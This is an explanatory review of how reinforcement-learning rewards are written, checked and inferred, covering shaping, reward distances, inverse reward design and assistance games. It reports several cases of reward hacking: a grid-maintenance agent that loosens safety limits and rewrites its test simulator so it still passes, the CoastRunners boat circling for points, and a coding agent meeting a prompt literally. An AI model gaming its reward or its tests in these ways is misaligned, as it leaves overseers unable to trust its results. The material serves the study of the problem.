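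Marklund and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 work on omitted attributes as one of the papers that describe how reward hacking could become catastrophic. They say it is unclear whether such scenarios are easy to avoid, and offer a more general theorem. In their example, a software agent maintains the code for an electricity grid and is rewarded for causing few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks once they had thought of them, but the theorem is about how many other tricks remain.

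It compares two kinds of ignorance. A policy chosen without any information about the world is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A highly capable agent that maximises a randomly chosen reward could rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold V somewhere between these two. They prove that a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if the number of bits it carries about the true reward is at least

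(1/p) · D(V, v).

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and v is slightly more than the true value that a capable agent gets by maximising an unrelated reward. D(V, v) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The factor 1/p appears because any particular good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

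The size of the requirement depends entirely on these numbers. With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is roughly the size of one photograph, and designers could easily provide that much. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme cases in mind, where describing one safe outcome takes terabytes and designers need millions or billions of these descriptions.

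Those quantities follow from strong assumptions. The theorem treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learned a flooded kitchen is bad would learn nothing about a flooded meeting room. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward. They argue that grouping would not help much, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are possible in exactly the same circumstances. That assumption seems doubtful for an office. Any exact arrangement of dust and furniture may be nearly impossible to produce, but some arrangement that counts as "clean, with nothing broken" is almost always possible. For a group that broad, p is close to 1 and the large multiplier disappears.

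The proof also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is achievable. But people formed their preferences in the world where the agent will work, and they probably know more about outcomes that can occur there than about those that cannot.

Marklund and colleagues show that imperfect rewards can be useful even under their own assumptions. They prove that, for any limit on the number of bits, some proxy optimised to some degree does better than the uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good. They call this Goldilocks' law. In the pressure table, for example, the peak is at about β = 0.2. But the proof shows only that a good setting exists, and the designers of the bleach robot could not have found theirs without counting rooms.

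Both theorems assume a fixed reward, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want while it operates. A simpler option, which neither theorem covers, is for someone in the office to notice the smell from the drain, stop the robot and change the reward.

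## How do engineers write and check rewards by hand?

Engineers would rather catch faults in a reward while writing it than after the robot has acted on them, but both sparse and shaped rewards have drawbacks. A sparse reward gives points only when the agent reaches the goal, so it defines the task clearly but makes learning slow. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 5 points for returning to its charging dock, only one sequence of ten moves leads there, and the untrained robot picks among four moves at random. It will find the dock about once in a million runs. All the other runs score 0, whether the robot nearly reached the dock or went in the wrong direction. A shaped reward adds hints along the way, such as a point for getting closer. The robot learns faster from these hints, but they also count towards its total, and it may collect more of them by not finishing the job.

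OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that most people play to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. It also scored more than any boat could by completing the course normally.

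DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. The same score works for people because they already know they are in a race. OpenAI suggested giving the agent that knowledge through human demonstrations or a little feedback on its runs. A designer can also fix the shaping reward itself.

### Hints that cancel out

Suppose the robot starts four steps from its dock, a run lasts at most 40 steps, and arriving ends the run. The designer gives 5 points for arrival, 1 point for each step towards the dock and nothing for a step away from it. A robot that goes straight to the dock earns 9 points, while one that steps back and forth for the whole run earns 20, because half its steps are towards the dock. If it steps back and forth but arrives on the last step, it takes 22 steps forwards and 18 back and earns 27. Without a time limit,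 it could collect points for ever. Giving more points for arrival would not stop the stepping back and forth in the 40-step run, since the robot gets those points however late it arrives.

The designer's mistake was to pay for steps forwards without charging for steps back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general repair called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

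F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Let the potential be minus the distance to the dock, and let γ be 1 for the moment. A step forwards now earns 1 and a step back costs 1.

| What the robot does in 40 steps | Arrival reward only | With +1 for each step forwards | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the dock | 5 | 9 | 9 |
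| Steps forwards and back throughout | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Dithers, then arrives on the last step | 5 | 27 | 9 |

The potential-based bonus ranks the three runs just as the arrival reward does, including the tie between arriving early and arriving late. With a discount factor slightly below 1, the early arrival would rank higher.

The bonuses cancel around any loop because each potential enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For a trip from A to B to C and back to A, the total is

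[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

With a discount, the bonuses over a run of T steps add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. In an endless run the first term shrinks to nothing, and nothing the robot does can affect the second, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a run with a time limit the first term remains, and the bonus depends on where the robot is when time runs out. The designer can remove this effect by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

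Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such bonuses. In one case from that period, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop.

A potential works like a first guess. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of the return to expect from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose estimates start from the potentials makes the same updates as one that receives the bonuses. A wrong guess can therefore slow the robot's learning, but experience will correct it. The designer has to know enough about the task to make a useful guess, such as one based on the distance to the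 goal or the number of subgoals completed. The method also preserves any fault in the original reward, so it would not help a designer who had put the 5 points in the wrong place. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses, which lack the method's guarantee.

### When a different reward works better

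Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but an agent with limited time or computing power may never find that policy. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto found that such an agent can do better by the designer's own standard when it trains on a reward that differs from that standard. Their work led to the formal reward design problem.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes the result on a small test task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it ate at the step before, and it cannot eat while it is thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The designer cares only about the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward for this task is a set of four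 numbers.

| State of the agent | Designer's standard | Best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

In the right-hand column, a hungry agent gains 0.04 per step by quenching its thirst, so it has a reason to drink before it discovers that drinking allows it to eat. The reward in the same column is twice as high when the agent is fed and thirsty as when it is fed and not thirsty, which would look like an error to anyone who read the column as a description of the task.

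An agent needs the hint only because its learning time and planning distance are both limited. Suppose a robot is four steps from its dock and can plan only two steps ahead. If it is rewarded only for arriving, all its plans score 0 and it has no reason to prefer one direction. With a hint at every step, such as a reward for moving closer, it heads for the dock. A reward that suits one agent may therefore not suit its successor. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) has an expert adjust the hints to the learner's policy during training. This requires an expert who already knows the best policy, which a designer with a new task does not.

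### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues used a version of Hungry Thirsty to watch people design rewards. All 30 participants had done reinforcement learning research or taken an in-depth course in it, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose the reward's four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. A reward counted as valid if the best policy under it kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy under the designer's standard.

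When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 were valid, so 53 per cent of the experts had failed to express the task correctly, although the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 are enough to do so.

The main cause was that people scored each state by how good it seemed, which 83 per cent of them did at some point. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. These numbers rank the states sensibly, but the agent maximises the total reward over time. It can collect 0.3 for each step without thirst by staying at the water and drinking. In the hardest layout the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching it before getting thirsty again. If it gets thirsty first, it loses a point for every hungry step on the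 way back to the water. Its best policy is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Almost all participants (97 per cent) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the unshaped one. Booth and colleagues treat this shaping as needless. But participants had a better excuse for shaping rewards than for writing invalid ones, because the researchers offered a bonus for agents that scored well over the whole of training, and shaping helps many algorithms learn this task faster.

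Trial and error causes a different problem, because a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and settings used to tune it. In a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward, which meant writing one, training an agent, adjusting the numbers and trying again. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the first. One reward kept its agents fed for at least four times as many steps with a discount of 0.8 as with 0.99.

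The participants' own rewards were fragile too. Booth and colleagues studied the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68 per cent), a reward they had rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test did not take into account which algorithm each participant had chosen, so some of the 15 may have picked well for their own set-up. This might not matter to a designer who never changes the algorithm. It matters more to researchers who use one reward to compare several algorithms, since the comparison will favour the algorithm they tuned the reward for.

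### A crash or a parked car

Rewards in published research have faults similar to those in Hungry Thirsty, a toy environment. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents and proposed eight checks that a designer can make on paper or by watching a trained agent. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, and failing any of the other four is a warning that it might.

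| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, without a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping |
| Order of preference | People agree that one trip is better than another, but it scores lower |
| Tolerance of risk | Driving and staying parked score the same at a crash rate that people would not accept |
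| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents have a bad habit that raises their score |
| Missing attributes | Something people care about, such as passengers' comfort, does not affect the score |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome, as when penalties for collisions and for repairs both cover damage to the car |
| Trial and error | The designers changed the reward to make their agent learn better |
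| Incomplete description | The published account leaves out the reward, the discount, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a run |

The second check takes a minute. Suppose a designer gives a car 1 point for each kilometre and subtracts 5 for a collision. On a 20-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 10 − 5 = 5, while one that stays parked scores 0. The reward fails the check because nearly everyone would prefer the parked car.

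A penalty of 50 gives the right order, because the crash now scores −40, but the third check shows that it is still far too lenient. A car that crashes once every 50 kilometres earns 50 points for the distance and loses 50 for the crash, so it scores the same as the parked car. With this reward, a penalty of N points makes driving and staying parked tie at one crash every N kilometres. A designer who would rather keep the car parked than accept more than one crash in a million kilometres must therefore set the penalty at a million points.

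Knox and colleagues could apply these two checks to nine of the published rewards. Seven scored the crash above the parked car. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable, based on a rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-road safety is the wrong standard, but leaving it out does not change the pattern.

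If a crash carries a penalty of a million points, an inexperienced agent that crashes often will correctly learn that it should not drive, and may never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the agent gets better. With the second approach, the final reward still reflects the right tolerance of risk, and the smaller penalty is only a temporary aid to learning.

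Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. One reward, for example, penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. They studied eight of these 13 papers closely, and none separated the shaping hints from the task or discussed whether the hints were safe. All eight research teams that described how they arrived at their rewards had used trial and error. This may be why Knox and colleagues saw no spectacular loopholes like the boat's, since a designer who watches the agent will tune those away. Milder loopholes can survive, as in the racing game, where the cars never took the fastest line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

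The crash check works because everyone agrees on the answer and the calculation is easy. Checking whether a reward encourages any undesired behaviour is much harder. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but described this one as impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

### Distances between rewards

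Engineers usually test a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead, because the training algorithm may be to blame for bad behavior and the reward may be wrong even when the agent behaves well. Suppose a designer wants a robot to wait at its dock, or in the corridor if it can't, and on the fire stairs only as a last resort. A reward that ranks the dock first but the stairs above the corridor will still send the robot to the dock. The mistake appears only when something such as a trolley blocks the dock and the robot waits on the stairs instead.

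Gleave and colleagues instead compare two rewards directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It should be zero when two rewards differ only in scale or in potential-based bonuses, since neither affects the best policy. The first step is to remove any such bonuses by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

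where S, S′ and A are randomly drawn states and actions. The added terms compare the average reward for leaving s′ with the average reward for leaving s, and any potential drops out. The second step is to take the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of moves that the designer chooses. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

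In a shorter corridor, the robot has three possible positions: the dock, one step away and two steps away. With a discount of 0.99 and all nine moves between positions counted equally, adding the potential-based bonus to the arrival reward gives an EPIC distance of 0, as it should. Adding 1 point for each step forwards instead gives a distance of only 0.08, although a robot trained on that reward would step back and forth for ever and never dock.

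This is consistent with the guarantee that Gleave and colleagues prove, which is that the true reward lost by training on the wrong reward is at most a multiple of the distance. The multiple grows with the length of time over which rewards matter. In the corridor, it allows a loss of thousands of points, although the robot has at most 5 to lose. The guarantee is useful only when the distance is extremely small.

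In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise EPIC on related grounds and propose a family of distances that take the environment into account. Each distance standardises both rewards, scales them to the same size and measures how far apart they are. One way to standardise a reward is to calculate how much better or worse each action is than moving at random. In the short corridor, where a robot that backs away from the far end stays put, this gives the following values.

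| Position and action | Arrival reward only | With +1 for each step forwards |
|---|---|---|
| One step away, step forwards | +0.14 | −0.78 |
| One step away, step back | −0.14 | +0.78 |
| Two steps away, step forwards | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Two steps away, stay put | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The two rewards differ on the most important step, the last one before the dock. After scaling, the STARC distance between them is 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are almost opposites. Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances bound the worst possible loss from above and below, so a small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large one means that optimising the wrong reward can do serious harm.

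The designer has to know the transition probabilities to get this extra precision, and the result holds only for the environment they describe. EPIC does not need them, so it can take account of moves that are impossible in the training office but possible in the next one. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that when one of the rewards is a learned model, EPIC relies on the model's scores for moves unlike any in its training data, and these scores are often inaccurate.

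To check a reward by comparison, the designer must already have a trustworthy one to compare it with. Researchers who build test environments usually do, as does an engineer checking whether a version of a trusted reward that speeds up learning still specifies the same task. For designers writing the first reward for a new task, who have no such reference, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several reward models trained in different ways and placing more trust in those that agree, though models trained on similar data may share the same mistake.

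### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

A designer without a reference reward can often find somebody who knows a good run from a bad one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use that person's judgements in a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient. The person ranks a set of runs, the reward ranks the same runs by their returns, and the coefficient is

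(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Adding potential-based bonuses to the reward does not change the result if the compared runs start from the same conditions.

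Muslimani and colleagues apply the coefficient to a driving reward that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a fourth option, a car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise, which averages 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, while a sensible person would rank it below. The reward and the person agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The measure combines Knox and colleagues' checks on preferences and risk, and it also rises as the reward's ranking gets closer to the person's.

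In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. With only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95 per cent with an added chart of the rankings. They also found the task less demanding with these aids. However, the coefficient was based on a simulated expert's ranking of 12 runs, which followed the task's own standard without error. The test therefore did not account for the mistakes a real expert might make or the time they would need.

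Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers supplied the preferences for the coefficient by comparing 148 pairs of clips. The six participants who saw the coefficient produced rewards whose agents landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the five who did not. These averages come from very few people, and the second group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, as it would be if one of the five succeeded completely and the other four failed.

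The coefficient did not save much labour. On average, participants adjusted their weights 44 times if they had the coefficient and 50 times if they did not. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to raise a smoothed version of the coefficient directly, so that the designer no longer has to set the weights.

The designer needs a varied set of runs for the coefficient to be useful. Suppose someone ranks three runs of the robot that starts four steps from its dock: going straight in, stopping halfway and not moving. With 1 point for each step forwards, these earn 9, 2 and 0, which matches the person's order, so the coefficient is 1. If the set also includes a run in which the robot steps forwards and back for all 40 steps, the person ranks that run last because it drains the battery for nothing. But it earns 20, the most of the four, and the coefficient drops to 0. Few people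 would think of including that run before a robot had produced one. Muslimani and colleagues take their runs from agents partly trained on several different rewards, so their method still requires some training, but not a fully trained agent for every reward the designer wants to check.

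## Can an agent infer what the designer meant by a reward?

Knox and colleagues' checks and the trajectory alignment coefficient expose a fault in a reward only if the designer thinks of a situation that reveals it. Inverse reward design leaves part of this work to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that designers write a reward with certain environments in mind and make sure the agent behaves well there. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those environments but may be poor evidence of what they want elsewhere. An agent that knows which environments its reward was written for can infer which true rewards the designers might have meant, and act cautiously where those rewards differ.

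### From the reward back to the intention

The method describes a reward by a list of weights w, one for each feature of a trajectory, such as the number of steps or the cells of grass it crosses. The value of a trajectory ξ is w · φ(ξ), which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the designer as someone who usually writes a good proxy but can make mistakes:

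P(w̃ | w∗, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w∗ · φ(ξ)]).

Here w̃ and w∗ are the weights of the proxy reward and the true reward, M̃ is the training environment, and E averages over the agent's behavior there when it follows the proxy. The designer is more likely to write a proxy that produces more true reward in training. β measures the designer's skill. A designer with a β of 0 picks proxies at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks one of the best.

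Bayes' rule turns this model around, so that the agent can start from the proxy and calculate how probable each true reward is:

P(w∗ | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w∗) · exp(β · w∗ · φ̃) / Z(w∗).

P(w∗) is the probability the agent gave to w∗ before it saw the proxy, and φ̃ holds the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. The normalising constant Z(w∗) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

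Suppose a robot in training can reach its target in four steps, two of them across grass, or in six steps along dirt. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward. The designer wrote a reward that sends the robot along the dirt. The only other reward the designer could have written would send it across the grass. With β at 1, the robot compares two possible true rewards that it initially considered equally likely.

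| Possible true reward | Value of dirt path | Value of grass path | Chance that the designer picks the dirt reward | Probability after seeing the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs nothing extra | −6 | −4 | 12% | 11% |
| Grass costs 3 extra per cell | −6 | −10 | 98% | 89% |

The dirt path is worth −6 in both rows, so the robot cannot tell from that value alone whether the designer minds about grass. The normalising constant distinguishes the two rows because it compares the dirt path with what the designer could have had instead. The result also depends on how skilled the robot assumes the designer is. The robot would give the grass penalty a probability of 77 per cent with β at 0.5 and 98 per cent with β at 2.

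Real designers can choose from an unlimited number of proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to work out its behavior under each one. Computing Z exactly is therefore impossible in most cases, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. Sample-Z sums over a limited random sample of proxies. MaxEnt-Z sums over trajectories instead, which makes the calculation the same as inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training, then treats that behavior as β demonstrations from an expert. β is larger when the designer is assumed to be more reliable.

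### Lava that nobody mentioned

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in an environment called Lavaland. The designer, Alice, expects her robot to meet dirt, grass and a target, but after training it also meets lava. Suppose the robot thinks the penalty for a cell of lava might be 0 or 10. No path in training crosses lava, so the values in the table above are the same for either penalty, and both fit Alice's reward equally well. The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It now has to choose between two routes.

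| Route | Cost if lava costs 0 | Cost if lava costs 10 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, one of them through lava | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Eight-step detour | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A robot that takes the reward literally treats the missing penalty for lava as zero and drives through the lava. A risk-averse robot takes the detour because its worst case is better. A robot that maximises average reward would take the detour only if it thought the probability that lava is harmful was above 40 per cent.

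People interpret language in a similar way, which linguists call pragmatic interpretation. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The listener reasons about a speaker who chooses words for a literal-minded audience, just as the robot reasons about a designer who chooses a reward for a robot that will follow it literally.

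The comparison also shows when an omission counts as evidence. If the training environment had contained the same two routes and Alice had still written a reward that sent the robot through the lava, the probability that lava carries a penalty of 10 would fall from 50 per cent to about 0.25 per cent, with β at 1. The robot therefore needs an accurate record of the environments Alice considered. If it wrongly believed that she had seen the lava, it would confidently drive in.

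### Four tests

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot touched lava in four versions of Lavaland. Lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps and none of the training map.

| Condition | What the reward was based on | What went wrong in the test | Result of inverse reward design with risk-averse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Separate indicators for dirt, grass, target and lava | Lava appeared for the first time | The robot avoided lava |
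| Reward hacking | Indicators from two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other | The robot entered the deceptive cells less often than a literal one |
| No lava feature, raw observations | A linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, each described by 50 numbers | Lava produced unfamiliar measurements | Much the same as in the simpler conditions |
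| No lava feature, classifier | The output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target | The classifier gave lava one of the three familiar labels | All methods did worse |

The third condition is the most encouraging, because neither Alice nor the robot had any concept of lava. Many formulas fit the measurements of dirt, grass and targets equally well but give very different values to the unfamiliar measurements that lava produces, so the robot could detect the disagreement and avoid the lava. In the fourth condition, the classifier discarded most of that information before the robot started its inference, and it had a fair chance of labelling at least one cell of lava as a target. A designer who wants the robot to notice unfamiliar things should therefore let it reason about the raw measurements.

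The researchers drew the proxy at random in the first two conditions and chose its values themselves in the other two. The experiments show that the inference works when its model of the designer is roughly right, but they do not test whether that model matches how people design rewards.

The robot's caution also depended on how it calculated the worst case. Suppose it has sampled two possible rewards, one that penalises only lava, by 10 per cell, and one that penalises only mud, by the same amount. For a path that crosses one cell of each, the worst case over the whole path is a penalty of 10, since neither reward penalises both. If the robot takes the worst case separately at each step, the total penalty is 20. The second method was substantially more robust in Lavaland. It works as long as each danger is penalised by at least one sampled reward, whereas the first needs a single reward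 that penalises them all.

A robot that judges options by their worst case also needs a reference point for scoring them. If it doesn't know whether carpet is better or worse than tiles, it will pick whichever one it uses as the reference point, because that one scores 0 and the other scores below 0 in the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average features of the robot's behaviour in training as the reference point, though they expected the right reference point to vary with the situation.

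### Getting more evidence from the designer

One reward is a small amount of evidence. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. Designers often find that a change which corrects the robot's behaviour in one environment spoils it in another, and separate rewards avoid this. The robot treats each one as evidence about the same true reward and multiplies the probabilities together:

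P(w∗ | all proxies) ∝ P(w∗) · P(w̃₁ | w∗, M̃₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w∗, M̃ₙ).

Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward for each environment with writing one reward for all of them. Thirty people set reward weights for a grid world, and 60 set them for a simulated robot arm working near a person and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time on average and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. The advantage remained when the researchers gave the single reward the same kind of Bayesian treatment, so most of it probably came from dividing up the work.

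Dividing the work helps only when it makes each part simpler. In further grid-world tests, separate rewards did better when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. The two methods did about equally well when every environment contained all five, since the designer then had to balance all of them each time. Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the path the robot should take. The studies therefore measured how well people turn a known behaviour into weights and did not test the harder job of deciding what the behaviour should be.

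In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the robot asks the designer questions. In the paper's example, Alice wants an assistant that buys cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a $7 non-stop one, but she doesn't notice that her reward has no penalty for overnight flights. Inverse reward design cannot fill the gap, because it learns from her reward only that the $7 flight was the best. The assistant therefore offers her two deliberately incomplete rewards, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Alice picks the second, because the inconvenience of flying overnight raises the effective cost of the $6 flight to $9.

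The assistant chooses the question whose answer it expects to reveal the most about the true reward. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five answers to small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than inverse reward design did, even when the researchers chose the questions at random. Behaviour improved further when the questions were chosen for how informative their answers were expected to be.

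The robot can also look for environments in which the current reward might fail. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, tested this on a simulated car merging into another lane. After each version of the reward, the car proposed the traffic situation that would best distinguish between the remaining possible true rewards, and the designer revised the reward to handle it. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards that led to fewer violations, such as collisions, with these proposals than with random or crowded situations.

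Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the robot's car crashed on a road with just two other cars. In others, it narrowly missed another vehicle, which the experts rated as poor driving even though it broke none of the seven rules the researchers used for scoring. This partly solves the designer's problem of having to imagine failures in advance. However, the car can propose only situations that its simulator can produce, so it will never ask about lava if the simulator doesn't include any.

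### A person who knows that the robot is learning

In all these methods, the designer supplies evidence and the robot interprets it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a more general model, a game in which a person and a robot act together. Both receive the person's true reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot should learn to serve the person's desires rather than adopt them, so if it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person, not for itself. Both players do better when the robot understands the reward, which gives the person a reason to teach it and the robot a reason to learn.

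A person can sometimes teach a robot what she wants more effectively by doing the task less well than she could. In one example, she makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

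If a robot assumes that people demonstrate tasks as efficiently as possible, they have a reason to behave differently. In a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and behaved better when it learned from demonstrations chosen to teach than from expert ones.

For years, researchers could solve such games only for tiny problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and dropped the requirement that the person act perfectly rationally. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) then trained an assistant for a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant sees what the person builds but not the plan of the house. It predicts the person's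 next actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to plan its own moves.

With a simulated person, the assistant cut the building actions the person needed from 200 to 158, and the pair completed 80 per cent of the house instead of 71 per cent. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm gave no help, because it mostly learned that placing blocks without knowing the goal loses points. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built some walls too tall and the player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

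### Prompts as incomplete evidence

Most people who instruct an AI system today write a prompt and never see a reward function. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes the prompt as a lossy projection of what the user wants, with the same role as a proxy reward. For example, a programmer who asks a coding agent to make a program fast may get one that is fast but impossible to maintain, because she took maintainability for granted and didn't mention it.

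*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game between person and robot to this problem. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its next action, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the user's effort in answering.

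If the lava has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful, the robot's best choice without asking is the detour, which carries a penalty of 8. If it asks first, half the time it learns that the lava is harmless and crosses it for a penalty of 4. Otherwise it takes the detour. The average penalty is then 6, so asking is worthwhile if it adds a penalty of less than 2. Asking about the lava's colour would also reduce the robot's uncertainty, but it has no value because the answer would not change the route.

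In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of simulated users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. The more general-purpose reasoning models reasoned, the fewer questions they tended to ask about what the user meant.

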